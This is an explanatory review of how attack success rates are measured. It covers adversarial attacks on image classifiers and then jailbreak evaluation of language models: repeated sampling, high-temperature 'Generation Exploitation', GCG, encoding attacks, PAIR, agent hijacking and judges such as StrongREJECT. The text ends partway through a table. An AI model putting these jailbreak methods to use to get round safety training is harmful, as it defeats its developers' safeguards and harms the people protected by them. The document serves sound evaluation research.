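θ sets how much time counts relative to distance. When it is 0, time doesn't matter, as in most papers, and when it is 2, time counts twice as much as distance. When attacks on MNIST were ranked with θ between 0 and 2, the ranking of L-infinity attacks stayed much the same. The ranking of attacks that limit the number of changed pixels changed considerably as soon as time counted at all. θ has no natural value, because it trades seconds against pixels, so a ranking based on one value applies only to an attacker with the same priorities.

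### 576 attacks and no overall winner

Sheatsley and colleagues, who work in Patrick McDaniel's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether any attack is the best at every budget. They took eight known attacks apart and recombined the pieces:

- four choices for the quantity that the attack tries to change
- three ways to decide which pixels matter most, one of which is to treat the gradient as it is
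- three distances
- four rules for taking steps
- a random start, or none
- a rewriting of the pixel values that keeps them in the valid range, or none.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

To rank the attacks, the researchers plotted the model's accuracy against the budget for each one. The lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget forms the lower envelope of these curves, which they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. An attack's score is the area between its curve and the envelope, and a smaller area is better. For attacks A and B above, the envelope follows A at budgets up to 4 and B from 8 onwards.

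No attack matched the envelope at every budget. The known attacks also weren't the best when ranked by the budget needed to bring accuracy on MNIST below 1%, which is a simpler measure. The best new L2 attack needed half the budget of the Carlini–Wagner attack, while the best new L-infinity attack needed only 8% less than the best known one. But picking the best of 192 attacks after seeing the results favours those that happen to suit MNIST.

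The rankings changed with the distance, the data and the model. They agreed fairly well within one distance but poorly between distances, and the CIFAR-10 rankings didn't hold for any of the other six datasets. The largest reversal came from adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, with or without clean ones. The ten best L2 attacks on the ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one, compared with about 288th for ten attacks picked at random. The researchers singled out this extreme case, but it shows that an attack's performance on undefended models can be a poor guide to its strength against a defence.

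Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that the area score favours attacks that do consistently well across all budgets, so an attack that is the best at 8/255 but poor elsewhere gets a bad score. Someone who only cares about 8/255 should compare the curves at that point. The experiments cover only untargeted white-box attacks, although the same method could rank others.

### Robust model or weak attack?

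An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and one of the most common errors in research on defences is to assume that the model is robust.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to black or white before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. The attack's success rate may be close to 0%. But moving a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1, and enough such changes can still fool the classifier. This is called gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradient information the attack relies on but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

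Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence with adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of how it works. Against the rounding defence, an adaptive attack could keep the rounding when it runs the model but ignore it when it calculates the gradient. If a defence makes random choices, the attack can average the gradient over many of them. Even the best available standard attacks aren't enough with default settings, because their designers tuned them on earlier models.

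Several comparisons can expose a weak attack without any knowledge of the true robustness.

| Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Larger budget against smaller | The larger budget never does worse |
| Many steps against one | Many steps do better |
| White-box against black-box | White-box does better |
| Designed changes against random ones | Designed changes do better |

The first follows from logic, since an attacker with a budget of 8 can reuse any change that worked at 4. The others hold for a properly applied attack. If random noise fools the model on images where the designed attack failed, the designed attack missed a change that works. Passing all four comparisons doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues include these tests in their checklist, and they warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it.

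### The DEEPSEC results

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC in 2019 as a platform for comparing many attacks and defences in a uniform way. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) found errors in all four attacks and the one defence he examined. The table shows DEEPSEC's success rates on digits beside the figures Carlini compared them with.

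| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, on DEEPSEC's model |
| Papernot and colleagues' attack | 76% | 95% | a standard software library |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100% | earlier work |
| Projected gradient descent | 82.4% | 100% | earlier work |

The first row is the best evidence because the model, the kind of attack and the budget (0.3 per pixel) are the same. Only the program that carries out the attack differs, and the success rate more than doubles. Chance doesn't explain the gap. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean. The last two rows are weaker evidence because earlier researchers may have attacked a different model.

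DEEPSEC also fails the simplest of the comparisons above, because one of its attacks on digits succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2.

The tests of defences had a more basic problem, because Ling and colleagues computed the attacks on an undefended model and then tried the same images on the defended ones. This measures only how well attacks transfer, though they described it as a white-box evaluation. An attacker with access to the defended model would compute the attack on that model. Carlini notes that most of the defences in the study offer no protection against the strongest known attacks.

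The denominators also differed, because the platform tested a defence only on the images that had fooled the undefended model. Against one defence, the one-step least-likely-class attack succeeded on about 52 of 134 images (39%) and the iterative version on 163 of 1,000 (16.3%). The one-step attack is weaker, but its rate is higher because its successes are divided by far fewer images.

Ling and colleagues averaged each defence's results over all the attacks. Carlini points out that such an average describes an attacker who picks a distance measure at random (L-infinity 50% of the time, L2 45% and the number of changed pixels 5%), then picks a random attack designed for that measure. A real attacker would instead use whichever attack works.

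### The strongest attack on each image

Suppose attack A fools a model on 60% of images, attack B on 55%, and at least one of them on 80%. Then both attacks fool it on 60 + 55 − 80 = 35% of images.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 35% | 25% | 60% |
| A fails | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Total | 55% | 45% | 100% |

If the model classified all these images correctly before they were attacked, its robust accuracy is 40% against attack A and 45% against attack B, but only 20% against an attacker who can use both. The average success rate of the two attacks, 57.5%, is the expected success rate of an attacker who chooses between them at random with equal probability.

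Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the 80%. Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on input x and 0 if it fails. Then

per-example success rate = mean over inputs x of [max over attacks a of s(a, x)]

The success rate of the best single attack instead takes the mean for each attack first and then the maximum, so it can never exceed the per-example rate. The individual rates of 60% and 55% don't determine the per-example rate, which could be anything from 60%, if B fools only images that A also fools, to 100%. If the two attacks succeeded independently, it would be 1 − 0.40 × 0.45, or 82%. A paper therefore has to record which images each attack fooled.

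The choice can change which defence looks better. Suppose defence P is the model above, and against defence Q, attack A succeeds on 70% of images, attack B on 20%, and at least one of the two on 72%.

| | Defence P | Defence Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two attacks | 57.5% | 45% |
| Best single attack | 60% | 70% |
| Strongest attack on each image | 80% | 72% |

P looks better by the best single attack, and Q looks better by the other two measures. The last row is the relevant one for an attacker who can try both attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example rate. This is most likely when one attack dominates or all the attacks are similar. Projected gradient descent and the basic iterative method, for example, differ mainly in their random start. Attacks on language models can differ more. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026),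 in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found a 19-point gap on one model between the best setting of an attack and the union of several.

The per-example rate assumes that the attacker can tell which attack has worked. A white-box attacker can check this on a private copy of the model, but someone who can submit only one image to an unknown model can't, and would have a 60% chance of success with attack A. The lower envelope of Sheatsley and colleagues takes the best single attack at each budget rather than combining attacks image by image, so in this example it would give a success rate of 60%, not 80%.

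Adding an attack can raise the per-example rate but never lower it. A defence tested against twenty attacks may therefore look worse than a less robust one tested against two. A fair comparison requires testing both against the same attacks.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is such a fixed set, with three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of the white-box attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and optimize different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the model misclassify it. Researchers can't easily weaken the test by accident because the number of steps is the only setting. The black-box attack offers some protection against masked gradients.

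RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack and ranks them by robust accuracy. One of its CIFAR-10 entries, a model from 2021, has a clean accuracy of 87.35% and a robust accuracy of 58.63% under AutoAttack. The combined conditional success rate of AutoAttack's four attacks is therefore 1 − 58.63/87.35, or 32.9%. The model's developers had added another attack to AutoAttack and obtained a robust accuracy of 58.50%, which the leaderboard also shows. The difference is small, but it illustrates that AutoAttack's result is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

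The bound can be loose for an unusual defence. Sheatsley and colleagues note that because AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks, it may fail where an attack that an expert designed for that defence would succeed. Adaptive AutoAttack, an extension by other researchers, searches for a suitable combination of attack and settings for each defence. RobustBench limits the kinds of defence it accepts in order to exclude those that merely obstruct gradients. Its maintainers also invite stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations.

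In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a third-party copy of results, was 71.07%. The copy lists only three models, none newer than 2023, so 71.07% is best read as a minimum for the leading result in 2026. A model at that level misclassifies about 29% of images under attack, including those it misclassifies without an attack. The figure applies only to small L-infinity changes, and a model that resists these may still fail against a rotation or a sticker.

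### A nearly flat curve in medical images

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), the success rate hardly depended on the budget. The researchers used seven methods to attack seven image classifiers (four convolutional networks and three vision transformers). They used four collections of medical images, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and five L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In the table, "transfer" means that they computed the attack on another model of the same family.

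| Models and setting | Range of success rates over the five budgets |
|---|---|
| Convolutional, white-box | 93.1–94.1% |
| Convolutional, transfer | 75.5–79.0% |
| Transformers, white-box | 99.5–100% |
| Transformers, transfer | 91.4–92.8% |

Increasing the budget sixteenfold never raised a success rate by more than 3.5 percentage points. Across all 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, attack and pair of models, the correlation between the success rate and the L2 size of the change was 0.03. Two measures of how closely the attacked image resembles the clean one had correlations of −0.11 and −0.04 with the success rate. Curl and colleagues conclude that the success rate is largely independent of the size and visibility of the change, and that papers should report the success rate, size and visibility.

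The recommendation is sound, but the data may not support the explanation. The researchers used models trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images. They counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and reported no clean accuracy. If the models were already wrong on most clean images, the success rate would be high and nearly flat whatever the attack did. A model that guesses at random among seven equally common classes is wrong 86% of the time.

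Two other results fit this explanation. Six of the seven attacks had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although some are much more sophisticated than others. Among the convolutional networks, the rate for a given target hardly depended on the surrogate, ranging from 72.0% to 73.5% for ResNet-50 and from 81.2% to 82.4% for Inception-v3. A model's errors on clean images are the same whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The attacks must have had some effect, since white-box rates were clearly higher than transfer rates. A more ordinary explanation for the white-box rates is that a budget of 2/255 was already enough to fool undefended models on nearly every image. Running the models at a budget of zero would show how much of each rate comes from clean errors.

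Carlini and Wagner's attack on digits gives another reason to report the size of the change. It reached easy and hard targets alike, but the hard ones needed much larger changes, a difference the success rate alone would not have shown.

### The surrogate in a transfer attack

A transfer rate depends on two models, so a low rate may mean that the target is robust or that the surrogate was a poor choice. Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model, trained on the same data. The same model without its defence is a good start. They also suggest using an adversarially trained surrogate, and attacks that fool several surrogates at once. If a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack on the defended model, masked gradients are probably weakening the white-box attack.

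The success rate depends just as much on the target model. In the source-image study by Ozbulak and colleagues, adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent on one vision transformer transferred to the other about twice as often as to AlexNet, although the gap depended on the choice of images. Papers that test transfer between similar models will therefore tend to report higher rates than papers that test it between different designs.

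Attack settings can change the ranking too. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops just after the surrogate's answer flips, which may not be far enough to flip another model's answer. Carlini and colleagues advise continuing until the surrogate gives the wrong answer with high confidence. Stopping early probably helps explain why the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is very effective on the model it attacks, had the lowest transfer rate of the three methods that Ozbulak and colleagues tested. However, their L2 and L-infinity attacks didn't have equivalent budgets, so the difference in method doesn't fully explain the gap.

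Using several surrogates also creates a risk that the target may be among them. In the medical-image study, one attack combined gradients from all the models in a family, and Curl and colleagues tested it on models of that family. They reported a transfer rate of 92.3%, about 11 points above the other six attacks and 1.1 points below its own white-box rate. They attribute this to combining models. But if the combination included the target, as their description implies, the attack had access to the target's gradients and the 92.3% isn't a transfer rate. To measure transfer, they would have to leave each target out of the surrogates used against it.

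## What does the rate count when the target is a language model?

Jailbreaking means getting a language model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker may reword the request, add text around it, translate or encode it, or change the model's generation settings. Papers on jailbreaking report an attack success rate, like papers on image classifiers, but the count is less reliable.

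Unlike a picture of a 0, a request for help with a phishing email has no correct label, so a judge has to decide whether a response counts as a success. An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Attackers therefore often try the same request many times, and researchers have to decide how to count the tries.

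### Requests or attempts

Suppose a researcher makes 50 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 60 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 requests. Dividing successful attempts by all attempts gives a success rate of 1.2%. Many jailbreaking papers would report 40%, because they count a request as a success if any attempt at it works.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while papers usually report the share of goals that the attacker reaches. A goal is normally one harmful request. Researchers can then report a higher rate for the same attack by making it easier for a request to count as a success.

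Chouldechova and colleagues treat each published rate as an estimate of an estimand, the real-world quantity it is meant to measure. Two rates are worth comparing only if their estimands are worth comparing. To define the estimand, a paper has to state which responses count as harmful, which population of requests the test set represents, what the attacker may do, and how the results of several attempts combine into one result per request.

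### The rate on unaltered requests

The conditional success rate for image classifiers excludes clean images that the model misclassifies. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of such an image is a harmful request that the model answers without an attack. Since the desired behaviour is a refusal, clean accuracy corresponds to the share of unaltered harmful requests that the model refuses. One minus this share is the baseline rate, the success rate with no attack. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts that users had shared online, already reported the baseline as a control beside its rates under attack.

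Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They used 160 questions, ten in each of 16 categories such as malicious software, hate and political activities. Without any attack, the success rate already ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 to 0.52 for Vicuna.

The average attack made Llama 3 less likely to answer, lowering the rate from a baseline of 0.39 to 0.29. Three prompts that users had shared online succeeded on at most 2% of the questions, probably because Llama 3 refused anything wrapped in such a prompt, including questions it would otherwise have answered.

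The results by category are similar. In six categories, the baseline averaged over the eight models was between 0.78 and 0.94, and in all six the attacks lowered it. In the other ten, they raised it.

| Categories | Unaltered questions | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Six with the highest baselines | 85% | 64% |
| Other ten | 15% | 43% |
| All 16 | 41% | 51% |

Across all sixteen categories, the average attack appears to add only 10 percentage points. In the ten categories where the models usually refused, it added 28 points. Including the other six makes the models look more dangerous and the attacks less effective.

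### Harmless requests in harmful sets

Chouldechova and colleagues ask whether baselines this high mean that the models are very unsafe or that the questions don't measure safety. They read the questions and found many that a model could answer without violating any reasonable interpretation of a provider's usage policy, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

They compared all ten questions on political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. Many of the questions ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a campaign. A model can reply that it can and ask for details, as Llama 3 did when asked for policy proposals for a candidate. Counting such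 a reply as a successful attack treats saying it can do something forbidden as doing it.

The way researchers write such questions may explain part of the problem. *Do Anything Now* gave a language model a scenario from OpenAI's policy and asked it for 30 questions that the policy barred it from answering. The researchers then checked by hand that each question was relevant to the scenario, but a question can be about a forbidden subject without asking for anything forbidden. Chu and colleagues took some of their questions from earlier sets and generated others by the same method.

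However, Chu and colleagues also had two people check that each question violated its category, so the dispute is partly between two sets of readers. Their categories combine the policies of five companies, so a question that OpenAI allows may break another company's rules. Those other rules don't support their statement that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered political questions despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition, which depends on OpenAI's policy alone. The detailed count covers only one of the 16 categories, but high baselines in five others suggest that many questions in those categories are harmless too.

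Harmless questions also make it hard to compare categories. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests, so those in one category may be much easier than those in another. If attacks on a model succeed for 67% of political questions and 34% of terrorism questions, the model isn't necessarily twice as vulnerable in politics.

### Should requests that the model already answers be left out?

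MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, describes a benchmark in its *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*. It argues that a tester needs a standard set of prompts that models refuse, since otherwise it isn't clear whether a jailbreak has worked. The same reasoning is used for misclassified images, but it only partly applies to language models.

Harmless requests shouldn't be in the test set for any model, and researchers can remove them by checking each request against the policy before they run any tests. But leaving out harmful requests because the model answers them without an attack hides its most serious failures. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, and an attack gets answers to two of the other ten. The conditional success rate, which counts only those ten, is only 20%, although an attacker can get answers to 92 of the 100.

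Random output can also make an attack with no effect appear to succeed. Suppose a model answers every request half of the time. A researcher sends each request once, keeps the half that the model refused, and then applies an "attack" that changes nothing. The model now answers about half of the remaining requests, so the attack has a conditional success rate of about 50%. The rate would be 0% for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input. A single refusal doesn't show that the model will refuse again, so the researcher also has to resend the unaltered requests and subtract the rate at which the model answers them from the attack's success rate.

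MLCommons keeps all the requests and reports what it calls the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable responses without attack − share of acceptable responses under attack

The same evaluators judge the responses with and without the attack, so an attack that changes nothing would have a gap of about zero between the two scores. This solves the problem with random output. MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack than without one.

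The gap can still be misleading by itself, because a model that performs badly without an attack has less room to get worse. If attacks raise one model's rate of harmful responses from 5% to 45% and another's from 60% to 90%, the gaps are 40 and 30 points. The second model has the smaller gap but gives harmful responses more often, both with and without an attack. A paper should report both rates as well as the gap.

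### What repeated tries do to the rate

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

any-of-K success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this gives the following values.

| Number of attempts, K | 1 | 90 | 392 |
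|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one success | 1% | 60% | 98% |

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the example of 90 attempts to show how much a rate can rise without any single attempt becoming more effective. They add that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks, because p changes if the attacker revises each attempt in response to the last refusal.

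The formula applies to one request, and p differs between requests, so two sets of requests can have the same average p and very different any-of-K rates.

| Requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 49 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.2 | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| A fifth have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the second set, repeating a request never changes the outcome. Real sets lie between these extremes, and the average p alone doesn't show where. For a given average, the any-of-K rate is highest when all requests have the same p, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit on that rate.

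*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the variation in p with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The average of p is α/(α + β). The chance that all K attempts fail is B(α, β + K)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function, so

any-of-K rate = 1 − B(α, β + K)/B(α, β)

With α = 1 and β = 4, the average p is 0.2 and the any-of-49 rate is 92%. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the average p is still 0.2, but the any-of-49 rate is only 46% because most requests have a p close to 0 or 1. A researcher therefore needs several responses to each request to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve, since one response per request gives only the average p.

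### The best of 392 responses against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a method named Generation Exploitation. It changes the settings that control how the model picks its words and leaves the request unaltered. Huang and colleagues compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for text to add to the request. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

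The two rates count different things. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps, added the final text to the request and generated one response. So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the share for which the only response succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing these rates to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

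The formula shows how much the number of tries could matter here. If all requests had the same p, an attack could reach 89% with a success probability of 0.56% per response in 392 tries, or 31% per response in six. Real requests differ in difficulty, so this calculation doesn't prove that GCG is the better attack, but it does show that we can't tell from the published figures which of the two is more effective.

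Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which both methods have 392 responses per request. GCG produces a new version of its text at each of the 500 steps, so a researcher could try 392 of these versions and count a request as a success if any of them works.

Attacks that generate the same number of responses can still take different amounts of computing time. In the benchmark of Chu and colleagues, GCG took 2,162 minutes on average to process all 160 questions, while Generation Exploitation took 341 minutes with 50 responses per question. An attacker with limited computing time might reasonably prefer Generation Exploitation. A comparison at equal computing time would test this, but the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 didn't hold computing time equal either.

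### Do the settings matter, or only the repetition?

Generation Exploitation changes the settings and also generates many responses, so either could explain its high rate. To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests but generated 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. They also added two higher temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words. At zero, it always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks unlikely words more often.

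On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Most of the gain therefore came from combining random settings with many tries.

The distribution of p explains how one rate can rise while the other stays flat. At low temperatures, the model gives nearly the same response every time, so most requests have a p close to 0 or 1, and repeating them rarely changes the result. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests, but more requests moved from practically zero to slightly above it. The average hardly changed, but with 49 tries even a small p gives a good chance of success. Raising the temperature therefore makes the model's results less like the second row of the table and more like the first.

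Huang and colleagues claimed that models are more vulnerable under some settings than others. The new results partly contradict this, at least for a single response. The evidence is less clear for the smaller chat model, with 7 billion parameters. Its single-response rate rose more noticeably with the temperature, so the settings seem to have some effect of their own on that model.

### Asking again as a baseline

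If repetition alone can produce a high rate, an attack that uses many tries has to beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions 50 times, unaltered, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the strongest of their 17 methods on this model, and less than 60% for most of the others.

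Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that they used a different judge, so the 83% isn't strictly comparable with the 88%. The 83% also includes the harmless questions. Repetition may also have been allowed more tries than some of the attacks it seemed to outperform. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the published rates as any-of-50, but Chu and colleagues describe one response for each attack prompt, and some of their methods use only a single fixed prompt.

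One comparison in the original benchmark avoids the problem with the judge. Generation Exploitation, one of the benchmark's 17 methods, asks the unaltered question under 50 different settings and counts as a success if any of the responses succeeds. On Llama 2, it reached 72% with the same judge as the other methods, higher than 15 of the other 16. Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore a strong baseline by the benchmark's own figures, although those 15 methods might do better with 50 responses each.

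Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 requests that were more plainly harmful. Llama 2 answered none of them when each was sent once. When they sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software, the any-of-100 rate was between 50% and 100%, depending on the judge. An informal human reading put it at about 42%.

If all 50 requests had the same p, a rate of 42% after 100 tries would mean a p of about 0.54%. A test with one response per request would then find no successes about 76% of the time. A model can therefore score zero in such a test and still give harmful responses to a persistent user.

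Nguyen and colleagues recommend a baseline that repeats the unaltered requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack, alongside a baseline with one response. The repeated baseline serves the same purpose as random noise in tests of image classifiers. If an attack reaches 85% in 50 tries and repeating the unaltered requests reaches 80%, the attack's design adds at most a few percentage points.

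### Is it wrong to count many tries?

One could object that an attacker can ask 392 times, so an any-of-392 rate describes the danger better than a single response does. After experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate in those experiments rose from 57% to 80% when the researchers repeated the attacks. CAISI also helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, an average of several hundred each.

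The objection is sound, and it doesn't conflict with the criticism of the 0.89. That comparison is flawed because one attack had 392 tries and the other had one. When both attacks get the same number of tries, the single-response rate and the any-of-392 rate are both legitimate, but they measure different things.

The number of tries can also change how attacks rank. Suppose one attack always works on 40% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of success per try on every request. With one try, the first attack leads by 40% to 5%. With ten tries they are level at 40%, and with 50 the second leads by 92% to 40%. Nguyen and colleagues saw two real attacks swap ranks when they changed the number and arrangement of tries. They propose plotting success against the number of tries, much as success is plotted against budget for images.

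The realistic number of tries depends on the system. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can generate thousands of responses, but a company that offers a model online may block an account after a series of refusals. The attacker also has to find the successful response among the failures. This is easy if the goal is an insulting message, but much harder if the goal is technical information the attacker can't check. In that case, one correct response among 392 may be of little use.

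### Variant sensitivity and union coverage

An attack with several adjustable settings raises a related problem, because researchers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple and colleagues call each combination of settings a variant and propose two measures to report beside the best rate:

variant sensitivity measure = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = requests on which at least one variant succeeds / all requests

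The variant sensitivity measure is 0 if all variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work. Union coverage is an any-of-K rate in which each variant is one try.

Maple and colleagues, for example, tested an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 variants on 100 requests, combining six degrees of encoding with six numbers of teaching examples. On the model Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average variant on 15.94%, so the variant sensitivity measure is (81 − 15.94)/81, or 0.80. Union coverage was 100%, because every request succeeded with at least one variant. The 81% is therefore well above the attack's typical performance and below what an attacker could reach by trying every variant.

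Both measures depend on which variants the researchers include. The published results for all 36 can be used to test how much this matters. Maple and colleagues define the degree of encoding by how many letters stay the same. In six of the variants, all 26 letters stay the same, so the "code" taught to the model changes nothing. These six variants are by far the most successful.

| Variants included | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
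|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Six with no letter changed | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 | 95% |
| Other 30 | 28% | 6.0% | 0.79 | at least 42% |

Researchers who tested only the six variants in the second row would report a sensitivity of 0.19, and the attack would look consistent. Adding the other 30 makes the same attack look very erratic. Researchers could raise the sensitivity further by adding variants that never work, since these lower the mean and leave the best rate unchanged. Another 36 of them would raise it to 0.90.

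Without the six variants that encode nothing, the best rate in the table falls from 81% to 28%. Maple and colleagues don't report how often Mistral-7B answers the unaltered requests, so it's unclear how much of the 81% comes from the attack.

Union coverage is harder to distort, because a useless variant doesn't change it. However, like the per-example rate for attacks on images, it never falls when researchers add variants. If the model's responses are random, each variant is also another try, so union coverage would rise even if all variants were identical.

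This affects the 19-point gap mentioned earlier between an attack's best setting and the union of several. The attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. With three different sets of instructions for that model, PAIR succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests to Mistral-7B, and at least one set succeeded on 88%. Maple and colleagues conclude that the instructions complement each other by succeeding on different requests. But if all requests were equally difficult and the three tries were independent, the union would be 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%. The observed 88% is lower, so it doesn't necessarily mean that each set of instructions suits different requests. Running the best set three times might have succeeded on just as many requests, but a researcher would have to test this.

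Maple and colleagues also discuss the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They agree that the best rate is a valid measure and want other measures reported alongside it. The objection is stronger against the variant sensitivity measure, since an attacker who knows the best variant has no reason to care about the average one. Union coverage matters to any attacker who can try several variants. Maple and colleagues ask that each paper list every variant with its own rate, so that readers can recalculate the best and mean rates for the variants they consider realistic. To recalculate union coverage, readers would also need the result for each request under each variant.

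## Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Counting tries and variants requires a way to tell a success from a failure. A language model may refuse, lecture the user, change the subject, answer half of the question or produce nonsense. The judge is the person, rule or model that sorts these responses into successes and failures, and two judges can produce very different success rates from the same responses.

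### Phrase lists, classifiers, scoring guides and people

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A response counts as a success if it contains none of them. The check takes almost no compute, but it detects only the wording of a refusal, so nonsense and evasive answers count as successes. It can also miss real successes, because a model may apologise and then answer anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that had a success rate of 0% on every model under a phrase list and up to 43% under another judge.

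A trained classifier learns from responses that people have labelled. It takes into account content as well as wording, and anyone who has the classifier can repeat the measurement. It works best on responses that resemble its training examples, but attacks often produce text that doesn't. Researchers must retrain it to change its definition of success.

Researchers can instead give a general language model a written scoring guide, which they can adapt to any definition of success. The verdicts depend on the wording of the guide and on the model. If a company runs the model and updates it, the same responses may get different scores.

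The other three are checked against human judgment, which is expensive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent $2,500 to have five people rate 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. Their automated judge can score 3,756 responses (a dozen attacks, each on 313 requests) for less than a dollar.

### The StrongREJECT score

Souly and colleagues built that judge because many papers counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, even though an attacker wants useful information. When they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for attacking GPT-4 with requests translated into Scots Gaelic, the responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

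Their scoring guide asks a language model whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), and how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If s and c are the original ratings, and r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8. A response that doesn't refuse and has ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales.

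An average score is not an attack success rate. With a success threshold of 0.5, ten responses that each score 0.6 have an average of 0.6 and a success rate of 100%. If six score 1 and four score 0, the average is still 0.6, but the success rate is 60%.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues used 17 attacks, four models and 60 requests, and took the median of the five human ratings as the reference. The table compares several judges with people on a scale of 0 to 1. The last column compares how judges and people ranked the attacks on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests with its own classifier.

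| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average distance from human score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
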